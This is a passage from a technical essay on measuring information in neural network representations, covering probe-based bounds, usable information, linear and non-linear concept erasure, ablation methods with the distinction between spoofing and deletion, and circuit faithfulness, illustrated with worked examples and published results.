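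In a larger network with the same kind of activation function, I(X;Z) also rose while the vectors spread out and fell as vectors of the same class clustered. When Goldfeld and colleagues constrained the weights to prevent tight clusters, the fall almost disappeared and test accuracy was 98 percent, compared with 97 percent without the constraint. Compression therefore doesn't seem to be the reason networks do well on new inputs. Geiger's survey also found the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for one. Goldfeld and colleagues also showed that binned estimates track clustering in networks without noise, so the early experiments had measured a real change in the geometry of the representation rather than a loss of information.

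The number of samples that any good estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of neurons in the layer. For one network with no more than ten neurons in any hidden layer, the theoretical guarantee required 4 billion samples. Goldfeld and colleagues used 4 million, after checking that more samples did not change the result. For a layer with thousands of neurons, meeting such a guarantee would take an impractical number of samples.

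### A lower bound from a probe

A researcher who cares about one particular target can avoid most of these difficulties by training a probe. Given a vector z, the probe assigns a probability q(y|z) to each value y of the target. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(y|z) over examples, where y is the true value. This average has two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Y|Z) + the average divergence of q from the true probabilities.

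The divergence is zero for a perfect probe and positive for any other, so the cross-entropy is never below H(Y|Z). Substituting it into the definition of mutual information gives

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

Suppose that half of the requests in a dataset deserve a refusal, so H(Y) = 1 bit, and that a probe has a cross-entropy of 0.3 bits on requests it was not trained on. The representation then holds at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 bits about whether a request deserves a refusal. (Most software uses natural logarithms and would report this loss as 0.208. Dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.)

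The bound can be far too low if the probe is overconfident. Suppose a probe is right 90 percent of the time but always assigns a probability of 99.9 percent to its answer. Each mistake then has a loss of almost 10 bits, so the cross-entropy is 0.998 bits and the bound is only 0.002 bits. If the probe assigns 90 percent instead, the cross-entropy falls to 0.47 bits and the bound rises to 0.53 bits. Temperature scaling corrects the overconfidence by dividing the probe's scores by a constant, here about 3.1, which researchers choose on separate data.

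Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, used a calibrated linear probe of this kind to test whether a robot heating a pan of wax represents its camera images in a way that shows the wax is overheating. The probe's accuracy was 87.0 percent with an ordinary colour camera and 96.9 percent with an infrared camera. The bound differed much more, at 22 percent of H(Y) for the colour camera and 80 percent for the infrared one. Accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other, because a probe that always gives the common answer already scores well. When Kim and colleagues gave both answers equal weight, accuracy fell to 62.6 percent with the colour camera and rose to 98.3 percent with the infrared one.

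Accuracy can be no better than guessing even when the representation holds information about the output. Suppose that 90 percent of requests are harmless, and that the representation divides them into two equally large groups, one 99 percent harmless and the other 81 percent. "Harmless" is the best guess in both groups, so no probe can be right more than 90 percent of the time. But the representation still holds about 0.08 bits of information about whether a request is harmless, which a calibrated probe can detect.

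### What a failed probe shows

If a probe's cross-entropy is 1 bit for a balanced binary target, the lower bound on the information is zero, but the representation may still hold the full bit. Proving that the information is absent would require ruling out every possible decoder, which no finite set of probes can do. For the same reason, researchers can't use probes to prove that a model trained to forget something no longer holds that information.

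A probe can also seem to succeed when the representation contains no information about the labels. For example, if 2,000 requests have random binary labels and the representation has 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can fit every label unless the vectors are linearly dependent. Its training loss then approaches zero, and the bound appears to be 1 bit. On new requests, the same probe assigns high probability to the wrong label half of the time, so its cross-entropy is well above 1 bit and the bound is negative. Masking most of the coordinates can reduce overfitting and so raise the held-out score, even though masking the same coordinates for every input can't add information.

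Held-out scores are uncertain too. If the loss varies between examples with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, its average over 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.016 bits. For the probe with a loss of 0.3 bits, it is safer to claim about 0.67 bits of information, which is two standard errors below 0.7. Trying many probes and reporting the best score on the same test set also biases the estimate upward.

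### Usable information

Instead of treating the limits of the probe as an error, we can include them in the definition of what we measure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) do this in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Let V be a class of readers, such as all linear ones. Define H_V(Y|Z) as the lowest cross-entropy that a reader in V can reach when it sees Z, and H_V(Y) as the lowest that it can reach when it sees nothing. The usable information is

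I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

If V contains every possible reader, the usable information equals the mutual information, I(Z;Y). If V is smaller but still contains every constant guess, the usable information lies between zero and I(Z;Y). When a probe fails on a large, clean sample, that is good evidence that the usable information for its class is low, but it proves nothing about the mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly non-linear encoding can have high mutual information but low usable information.

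Xu and colleagues also bound the error from estimating usable information on n examples. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, it is at most

4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/n),

where R measures how well the readers in V can fit random noise, and B limits the size of their log-probabilities. Richer classes have a larger R and so need more data. The bound is loose: with B = 10, 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the second term alone is about 0.54 in natural units, or 0.78 bits. In practice, held-out data are a more useful check.

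Processing can increase usable information, although it can't increase mutual information. In Xu and colleagues' example, decrypting a message raises the usable information for a realistic reader from about zero but doesn't change the mutual information with any label.

A small perturbation can have the same effect. In the earlier example, two coordinates, a and b, are each +1 or −1 at random, and the target is whether they match. The vector (a, b, 0) holds the full bit, but the usable information for linear readers that output probabilities is zero. Adding 0.01 × a × b to the third coordinate changes the vector by only 0.01, but the sign of that coordinate now gives the answer. A linear reader with a large enough weight on it can extract the whole bit. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the change.

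A method that hides information from one kind of model may fail against another. Xu and colleagues tested methods that train a network to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from an adversary. On three standard datasets, the methods worked against the kind of neural network used as the adversary in training, but other kinds often extracted more information.

### Linear concept erasure

Linear concept erasure is a clear example of a gap between mutual and usable information. It changes a representation so that linear readers can't predict a concept from it. A representation is linearly guarded if no linear reader can beat a constant guess, as measured by cross-entropy or any other convex loss. *LEACE* (2023) shows that this happens exactly when the average vector is the same for every value of the concept.

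One direction of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. A linear reader's average score over all harmful requests equals its score for their average vector, and its average loss over those requests is at least the loss from giving each of them that average score. The same holds for harmless requests. If the two groups have the same average vector, they also have the same average score, so a reader that always gives that score does at least as well as the original reader.

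The LEACE method makes the class averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change among methods that apply one linear map and one shift. It first rescales the representation so that all directions vary equally and independently. It then applies constant replacement along the directions in which the class averages differ, setting each vector's component along them to the overall average, and reverses the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that LEACE removes at most one direction in the rescaled coordinates for a yes-or-no concept.

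The first test used BERT's representations of short biographies. After the erasure, logistic regression could predict a person's gender no better than by guessing, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The average gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly predicted their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the profession classifier on the erased representations raised its accuracy to 78.1 percent but widened the gap to 0.158, so much of the bias returned even though linear probes could no longer detect gender.

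Linear erasure can leave all of the information in place, as the (a, b) example shows. The average vector is (0, 0) whether or not the signs match, so LEACE changes nothing, and a reader that multiplies the coordinates still recovers the full bit. A linear score can recover part of it. The rule "predict a match if a + b is greater than 1" is right for three of the four combinations, and its answers carry 0.31 bits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers convex losses, because counting errors after a yes-or-no decision is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes a similar point about AUROC, a common score that measures how often a reader ranks a positive example above a negative one.

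The network's later layers can also undo the protection. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves that a linear classifier for another task, with two possible answers, can't reveal the erased concept through those answers. The proof assumes that the representation is guarded against readers that round their probability to one of two values. The 75 percent rule shows that the vector (a, b) doesn't meet this condition.

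With more than two answers, the protection can fail completely. Suppose a model scores four replies as a + b, −a + b, −a − b and a − b and gives the reply with the highest score. Each combination of signs leads to a different reply, so a second linear reader given only the model's choice can recover the whole bit, which is whether the signs match. Choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, even though the scores themselves are linear. A language model's last step also turns linear scores into probabilities for thousands of possible words, so linear erasure just before that step doesn't guarantee an output free of the concept.

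Equal averages over the whole dataset can hide differences within parts of it. Suppose that a coordinate is +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless requests about banking, and the reverse for an equal number of requests about other subjects. The overall averages for harmful and harmless requests match, but a separate linear reader for each group can detect harm perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes global guardedness from a stricter condition that must hold within each category of the task.

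### Erasure against non-linear readers

Preventing every reader, including non-linear ones, from recovering a concept is much harder. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can do this while preserving the rest of the representation, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could hold the concept in encrypted form. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called the task "largely an open problem".

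Several earlier methods map the representation into a larger space of non-linear features and perform linear erasure there. This protects only against readers that are linear in those features, as Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. They trained several kinds of non-linear reader on the erased representations and recorded the highest accuracy. With the best earlier methods, that accuracy remained 8 to 14 percentage points above what always guessing the most common answer would achieve.

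Obliviator reduces a measure of dependence called HSIC, which adds up the correlations between many smooth functions of the representation and of the concept. With a suitable choice of functions, its true value is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent. In the paper's tests, Obliviator reduced the accuracy of the non-linear readers to near chance. How much it harmed other tasks varied. The harm was smaller when the method could use the labels of the task to be preserved, and profession accuracy fell only mildly with representations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model.

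*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) further reduced the loss of other information. Its method trains one network to produce an erased vector and a second to rebuild the original from that vector and the concept's value. Because the second network is given the concept, the erased vector needs to carry only the remaining information. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes HSIC between the erased vector and the concept. With BERT representations of biographies, classifiers could predict gender from the erased vectors with about 56 percent accuracy, roughly the level of guessing, and profession with about 74 percent. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator's profession accuracy was 56 percent, or 61 percent when it used profession labels. With representations from LLaMA-3.2-1B, gender accuracy was still about 63 percent, so erasure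 was less complete.

Simai and colleagues prove that the erased vector holds no information about the concept, and keeps all the other information in the representation, if the rebuilding is perfect and the vector is exactly independent of the concept. Training on a finite sample doesn't guarantee either condition. The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the representation, which is unlikely for gender and profession. Their experiments, and those of Akbari and colleagues, are strong evidence that the readers they tried can use little of the information about the concept, but they don't refute the conjecture in *LEACE*.

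Newer methods also try to limit side effects. *MANCE* (2026) adjusts the edits made by other erasure methods, linear or non-linear, so that the edited vectors stay within the range the model naturally produces. This preserved more of the unrelated information over a wide range of settings.

### A protocol for comparing masking with perturbation

The vector (a, b, 0.01ab) shows how much the choice of reader can affect a comparison. Suppose the network's later layers use only the sign of the third coordinate to decide whether a and b match. The table shows how many bits each reader obtains about the match after various changes to the vector.

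| Change | Network's fixed reader | Retrained linear reader | Retrained non-linear reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third coordinate masked | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise of standard deviation 0.01 on every coordinate | 0.37 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 0.02 added to the third coordinate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First coordinate masked | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First and third coordinates masked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fixed reader performs equally badly when the third coordinate is masked, when 0.02 is added to it, and when two coordinates are masked, but only the last change removes any information. Using only a linear probe, we would conclude that masking the third coordinate destroys all the information and that noise destroys half of it, although almost none is lost in either case.

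A fair comparison starts by fixing the target, which may be the true label, the model's original prediction or a concept. It also fixes the exact set of activations that the reader, a model trained to predict the target, receives. In a transformer, this includes choosing the token positions. The inputs should be the same for every change, with the same split into training, calibration and test data. The researcher applies the change to all three parts and then trains a new reader from scratch. Results from the old reader are worth reporting separately because they measure what the existing network can still use.

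The researcher should use both linear readers and non-linear readers of several sizes and types. Akbari and colleagues report the strongest result, which is sensible as long as the researcher picks the strongest reader using data other than the test set. The researcher should report the bound in bits, with its uncertainty, alongside the accuracy. For random noise, the researcher should draw fresh noise for each example and repeat the experiment with several random seeds.

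Masking and noise also need to change the representation by comparable amounts. In a representation with 4,096 coordinates, each with variance 1, setting 410 coordinates to their averages changes the vector by a mean squared distance of 410. Adding noise of variance 0.1 to every coordinate changes it by about the same amount. No single pairing is obviously right, so it's better to test a range of mask sizes and noise levels and compare the full curves of remaining information.

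Finally, a mask aimed at particular coordinates or directions needs a control that masks the same number at random. *LEACE* used one to test how much language models rely on grammatical information. Erasing parts of speech at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. In the smallest model tested, Pythia-160M, random erasure raised the loss from 0.90 to 0.99, so some of the damage in that model was unrelated to grammar. An older erasure method, SAL, raised LLaMA's loss to 3.24 bits, more than the 2.90 bits for a predictor based only on how common each token is. Both methods target the same concept, so SAL's higher loss probably reflects damage to other information. The number of directions removed also matters. LEACE removed 17 dimensions to erase parts of speech from BERT, while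 an older method that repeatedly trains and removes linear classifiers removed 360 and still left some of the concept readable.

Even with all of these controls, each score is only a lower bound. If the best score is 0.9 bits before a mask and 0.4 bits after it, at least 0.4 bits have survived, but the mask may have removed no information and only made the target harder to decode. To show that information was lost, a researcher needs an upper bound on what remains. That bound has to be derived from the operation itself, which is possible, for example, when a constant replaces the whole representation or when noise of known variance is added to a signal of known variance.

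## What does replacing part of a model with a constant reveal?

Researchers replace a component's output with a constant to find out what the model uses the component for. The component can be a neuron, a direction, an attention head or an MLP block (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token position separately). A constant carries no information about the input, so the replacement removes whatever information the component supplied. The constant can also push later layers toward wrong outputs, so the damage to the model's performance may overstate how much information the component supplied.

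### How an ablation works

The researcher first runs the model on an input x and records the probability it gives each possible output. The researcher then runs the model on x again, but replaces the value A(x) of a chosen component A with another value a. Later layers compute their results from the altered activations, so the change can spread through many of them. The researcher compares the two outputs and averages the difference over many inputs.

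Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this average the ablation loss gap. If M(x) is the original prediction and M_A(x, a) is the prediction with component A set to a, the gap is

Δ = E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))].

For language models, the loss L is the KL divergence between the original model's output probabilities and the ablated model's. It is zero when the two match, and it grows as the ablated model gives less probability to answers that the original model favoured. Because L compares the ablated model's predictions with the original model's, not with the correct labels, an ablation that fixes the model's mistakes still increases L.

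### What each replacement tells the later layers

Much of this research uses one task, indirect object identification. The model reads an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". Researchers choose among several replacement values.

| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | What it still tells the later layers |
|---|---|---|
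| Zero | A vector of zeros | Nothing about the input or the task |
| Mean | The component's average over a dataset | What the inputs in the dataset have in common |
| Resample | Its value on another input, drawn at random | The common features, plus details of the wrong input |
| Counterfactual | Its value on an edited copy of x, for example with other names | Everything the edit left alone, plus the new names |
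| Optimal | The constant that changes the output least | Whatever helps most, on average, when the input is unknown |

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is independent of the input, and partial if it can depend on the input. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the edited sentence keeps the length and wording of the original. Adding noise to A(x) is also partial, and the other four methods are total.

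Whether an ablation is total depends on the dataset. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over a reference dataset and its deviation from that average on a particular input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If every sentence in the dataset should be followed by a name, the average can encode that a name comes next, and mean ablation leaves this in place. Within that dataset there is no information about this to lose, because the next word should always be a name. But if we add sentences from other tasks and replace the component's output with each task's own average, the replacement reveals the task, so the ablation is no longer total.

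Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. They recommend zero ablation to researchers who want to find the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to those who take that behavior as given. They demonstrate the difference on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the program only passes on each character's position. Positions are the same for every input, so resampling that connection changes nothing, whereas zeroing it removes information the program needs. Three automatic search methods that relied on resampling had seemed unable to recover the true circuit because the official answer assumed zero ablation, but all three perfectly recovered the circuit that resampling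 requires.

The constant can also depend on the input by accident. Li and Janson averaged activations separately at each position in the sentence. If only one sentence is long enough to reach a late position, the average there is that sentence's own activation, which identifies the sentence. To avoid this, they pooled activations from the late positions before averaging.

### Deletion and spoofing

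Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can damage the output. Deletion removes information that the later layers need. Spoofing gives those layers false information, which may make the model treat one input like another, or may conflict with the other components' outputs and produce a combination that never arose in training.

Suppose that half of all requests are harmful and that the later layers get all their information about whether a request is harmful from one attention head. The head outputs 6 for harmful requests and 4 for harmless ones. The model refuses with 99 percent probability when the output is 6, 50 percent when it is 5 and 1 percent when it is 4. The probability follows a logistic curve, so at 0 it is about one in ten billion.

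| Ablation | Replacement value | Remaining information about harm | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 bits | 16.5 bits |
| Resample | 6 or 4 at random | 0 bits | 3.2 bits |
| Mean | 5 | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

The three ablations delete the same information, but the largest gap is 18 times the smallest. Setting the value to 0 makes the model respond as if every request were far more harmless than any real one, so it almost certainly answers the harmful ones. Resampling makes it confidently wrong half of the time. Setting the value to 5 gives answering and refusing similar probabilities, which is sensible when the information is missing.

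Spoofing is a different problem from using a replacement outside the component's normal range, which researchers often worry about. Here, 5 isn't misleading even though the head never writes it in normal operation, while 6 is a common output that is badly misleading when the request is harmless.

### The least damaging constant

Optimal ablation replaces the component with the constant

a* = argmin_a E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))],

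which is the value of a that gives the smallest loss gap. Li and Janson prove that no total ablation has a smaller gap. Write g(a) for the gap with constant a, and let R be the replacement used by some other total ablation, which may be random. R is independent of the input, so its gap is simply the average of g over the values that R takes:

Δ = E[g(R)] ≥ g(a*) = Δ_opt.

The inequality holds because an average can't be lower than the minimum. The proof fails for partial ablations, which could use a separate good value for each input.

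If another total ablation has a gap Δ larger than Δ_opt, the excess Δ − Δ_opt is due entirely to spoofing, since a* does less damage and carries no more information about the input. The optimal gap may still include some spoofing, because every possible value might slightly distort what the later layers compute.

The mean is the optimal constant when the later computation is linear and the loss is squared distance. Neither condition usually holds in a language model, and there is no formula for the optimal constant a*. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent, so the gaps they report may be slightly above the true minimum.

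### How much of the measured damage is spoofing?

Li and Janson ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on the indirect object identification task. The last column gives the median, across these components, of the gap under optimal ablation divided by the gap under the other method.

| Ablation | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap |
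|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% |

For the median component, then, at least 89 percent of the damage from zeroing came from spoofing rather than lost information. For resampling, it was at least 82 percent, and for replacing with the mean, at least 67 percent.

Counterfactual ablation preserves more information than any of the total ablations, yet its average gap is about eight times that of optimal ablation. The edited sentences contain different names, so a component that handles names now supplies the wrong ones. This effect is small for the median component, which suggests that a few components account for most of the difference.

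The choice of ablation method also changes which components look important. The ranking by optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking by counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

These numbers come from one narrow task in one small model, and the choice of constant sometimes matters much less. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five selected heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points, and replacing them with their averages lowered it by 36.3. Zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6 points. Both replacements indicate that the selected heads matter for mathematics, but this doesn't rule out spoofing, since both constants could give the later layers misleading input.

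Replacing outputs with zero can do less harm than replacing them with their averages. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, found that it did significantly less harm when they ablated growing numbers of feature maps (the outputs of one filter across an image) in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The likely reason is that these networks use an activation function that outputs zero when a filter's pattern is absent. Suppose a unit is 0 for nine images in ten and 10 for the rest. Its average is 1, which it never produces, while 0 is its normal output when the pattern is absent. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer has no such null value for a component's output. Training a network with random units switched off can create one, because the later layers learn to work with zeros.

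### From a loss gap to bits

A loss gap sets an upper limit on the number of bits removed. It doesn't measure the exact number, since the head in the example had three different gaps for the same loss of information.

To see why, treat the ablated model as a probe. Its later layers, with the constant in place, are a reader that predicts the original output from the activations that remain, Z_kept. Let Ŷ be an answer drawn at random from the original model's probabilities. The cross-entropy of the ablated model's predictions of Ŷ is H(Ŷ|X) + Δ, if we measure the KL divergence in bits. No reader's cross-entropy can be below H(Ŷ|Z_kept), so

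information lost = H(Ŷ|Z_kept) − H(Ŷ|X) ≤ Δ.

This holds for every total ablation, and the optimal one gives the tightest limit. In the example, the model's answer carries 0.92 bits about the request, slightly less than 1 because the model chooses with a little randomness. Ablating the head loses all 0.92 bits, which equals the gap at the mean. In GPT-2 small, the average optimal gap of 0.0035 is about 0.005 bits, assuming the usual natural logarithms, so removing a typical component loses almost no information about the model's answer.

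As with probes, a small gap proves that the remaining activations hold nearly all the information about the model's output, but a large gap doesn't prove that they lack it.

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, had GPT-2 small predict the third letter of acronyms, such as the O in "CEO" after "The Chief Executive Officer (". Working from the last layer to the first, they permanently replaced each head whose removal changed the predictions little. With mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average, so that the model adds the same vector for every input, they could replace all but 2 of the 144 heads and keep an accuracy of 99.9 percent. The information about the third letter therefore comes from those two heads, the MLP blocks and the original word vectors. When they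 used zeros instead of averages, accuracy collapsed once they had removed more than about 20 percent of the model's parameters. That collapse isn't evidence that the information was lost, because zeros delete no more information about the input than averages do.

Li and Janson similarly use optimal constants to find the depth by which a model's last position has received the information used to predict the next word. Only attention moves information between positions, so they replaced the output of every attention layer after a chosen point with a constant at the last position. The prediction then depended only on the vector already there. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, the loss fell below 0.01 when the replacement started at around layer 35, so by that depth the last position holds nearly all the information about the model's next word.

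The information in a component doesn't predict the damage from ablating it either. Morcos and colleagues estimated the mutual information between each unit in their image networks and the image's category, and found that it poorly predicted how much the loss rose when they zeroed the unit. They got similar results with selectivity, which measures how strongly a unit prefers one category. Its correlation with damage was 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 networks, where more selective units tended to be less important. We should expect a weak relationship, since other units may carry the same information or the network may not use it.

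### Backup components

Ablation can also understate a component's role. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model increased another layer's effect, which partly compensated for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this self-repair also occurs when individual attention heads are ablated, across the full range of training text, although it is imperfect and noisy.

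*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from indirect object identification. Three heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, help write the correct name to the output. The model normally scores the correct name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Ablating all three heads changed this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

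Redundancy alone can make the loss from removing components together exceed the sum of the losses from removing them separately, but these backups also contribute much more when the name movers are removed than when they are present. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every test that examines one component at a time in the intact model. They therefore measure each head's effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40 percent, so the result depends on which heads are removed as well as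 on how much damage the removal does.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent self-repair comes from counterweights already present in the intact model. Suppose one head adds 3 to the correct name's score and a later head, the counterweight, subtracts a third of whatever the first one added. Removing the first head lowers the score by 2 instead of 3, because the later head no longer subtracts 1. This looks like compensation, although no backup has switched on. In the indirect object task, all seven heads that followed the paper's formula for this effect were counterweights. Both mechanisms may well operate in the same model, since Gong and colleagues' backups gain influence while counterweights lose it.

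Either way, a small loss gap is still good evidence that the information about the output survives, but it does little to show that the ablated component played no part in producing the output.

### Testing a circuit by ablating everything else

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers believe carries out a particular task. They usually test its faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model still performs the task.

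The best-known circuit, for indirect object identification, recovered 87 percent of GPT-2 small's margin between the two names when its discoverers replaced the other heads with averages. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with small changes and got very different scores. The score rose when they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, reaching a median well above 100 percent in the version closest to the original hypothesis. It fell when they used resampled activations instead of averages, or ablated at every token position. It also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages. Individual sentences varied widely around the average score, so the circuit often failed to match the full model on a given sentence.

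Keeping only the circuit is a much harsher test than removing it. In *Through the Looking Glass*, removing a circuit gave results within seven percentage points of each other under zero, mean and resample ablation. When the researchers kept the circuit and replaced everything else, the original prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zero ablation, 5 percent with mean ablation and 3 percent with resample ablation. The higher figure for zero ablation is misleading, because some components outside the circuit lower the predicted word's score, and zeroing them removes that effect.

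Optimal ablation makes small circuits look considerably better. For circuits with 1,000 connections, Li and Janson found a loss gap 32 percent lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62 percent lower than with averages and 88 percent lower than with resampling. It also changes the verdict on the circuit that researchers had built by hand. Under the other methods, an automatic search found smaller circuits with gaps about 85 percent lower, which would mean that the manual circuit was poor. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29 percent better. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing by the ablated components had inflated the earlier gaps. This seems right to me as far as information about the individual sentence goes, since constants can't supply any. But

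 the constants are tuned to the task, so they may supply what its sentences have in common, such as the need for a name.

### Is a circuit specific to its task?

Even if ablating a circuit ruins a task, the model may need that circuit for everything it does. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions.

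For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit of the model with EAP-IG and RelP, two fast approximations of ablation. The task's circuit consisted of the units that ranked in the top 10 percent for at least half of the examples. They built one version of the circuit from whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and another from individual MLP neurons. Then they zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

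In the table below, reuse is the median share of an example's own circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is the drop in accuracy on a task from ablating its own circuit minus the drop from ablating another task's circuit, in percentage points.

| Units | Scoring method | Reuse | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
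| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The component circuits are consistent from one example to the next but hardly specific to the task. With EAP-IG, ablating the addition circuit harms the model's answers to science questions about as much as ablating the science circuit does. The neuron circuits overlap little between examples, but ablating them does damage that is much more specific to the task.

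Li and Subramani also ablated random sets of the same size and type as controls. Ablating the EAP-IG component circuits lowered accuracy more than ablating these controls did, by an average of 56 percent of the model's original accuracy. For the RelP component circuits, the average difference was 11 percent. A circuit can therefore pass the standard test of importance and still reveal little about a particular task. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks, which probably do general work that every task needs.

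The scoring method also affects which components the circuit includes. On a scale where 1 means identical, the two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

The main findings held when Li and Subramani repeated the experiments with averages instead of zeros. Across pairs of tasks, the drops in accuracy from the two ablations had a correlation of 0.97 for component circuits and 0.80 to 0.86 for neuron circuits. The contrast between components and neurons is therefore unlikely to be a side effect of using zeros. To separate deletion from spoofing, they would have needed optimal ablation. The models were also fairly small, and none of the tasks required a long answer.

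A result in Gemma-2-2B shows how large spoofing can be. Li and Subramani repeated the tests there with features, which are directions that a separately trained network extracts from the activations. Zeroing the 256 features shared by most indirect object sentences left accuracy at 100 percent. Zeroing each sentence's own top features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 natural units, or 17 to 29 bits. They infer that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from sentence to sentence. Picking one name out of a thousand takes only about 10 bits, so lost information can't explain the whole drop.

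## What does adding noise to a representation reveal?

Researchers can add noise to a representation in any amount, whereas replacing a component with a constant removes all of that component's information. Weak noise perturbs the representation slightly, and noise much stronger than the signal works like a mask. Gradually raising the noise level can show how precisely the network must represent each feature and what it outputs when the input has little effect.

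### Information bottleneck attribution

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, used noise to score how much each region of an image contributes to a classification. Their method, information bottleneck attribution (IBA), replaces each feature z in one middle layer with

z̃ = λz + (1 − λ)ε,

where λ lies between 0 and 1, and ε is Gaussian noise with the mean and variance that the feature has across many images. At λ = 1 the feature passes unchanged. At λ = 0 only noise remains, so the feature is fully masked. Because the signal shrinks as the noise grows, the later layers still receive values of roughly normal size.

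The method then looks for the values of λ that preserve the classification while passing as few bits as possible. It minimizes

classification loss + β × bits passed,

where β sets the price of a bit. For a single image, the search starts with λ at about 0.993 everywhere and takes ten steps, each with ten noisy copies of the image. The network's weights stay fixed. Adding up the bits at each location gives a heatmap of the image.

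To count the bits for one feature, the method compares two distributions: the one that z̃ has for this image, and the Gaussian with the feature's usual mean and variance. The KL divergence between them, in bits, is

−log₂(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² + λ²s² − 1] / (2 ln 2),

where s is the number of standard deviations between z and its mean. Suppose a feature has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and its value for this image is 5, so s = 2.

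| λ | What the later layers receive | Bits counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exactly 5 | Unlimited |
| 0.5 | 4 on average, with standard deviation 0.5 | 1.18 |
| 0 | 3 on average, with standard deviation 1 | 0 |

The first count is infinite because the value is exact. At λ = 0.5, a feature equal to its mean would count for only 0.46 bits, because the result would look more like ordinary noise.

Averaged over images, this count is an upper bound on the mutual information between the original and the noisy feature. Write p for the true distribution of z̃ and q for the reference Gaussian. Then

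I(Z;Z̃) = E[KL(p(z̃|z) ‖ q(z̃))] − KL(p(z̃) ‖ q(z̃)),

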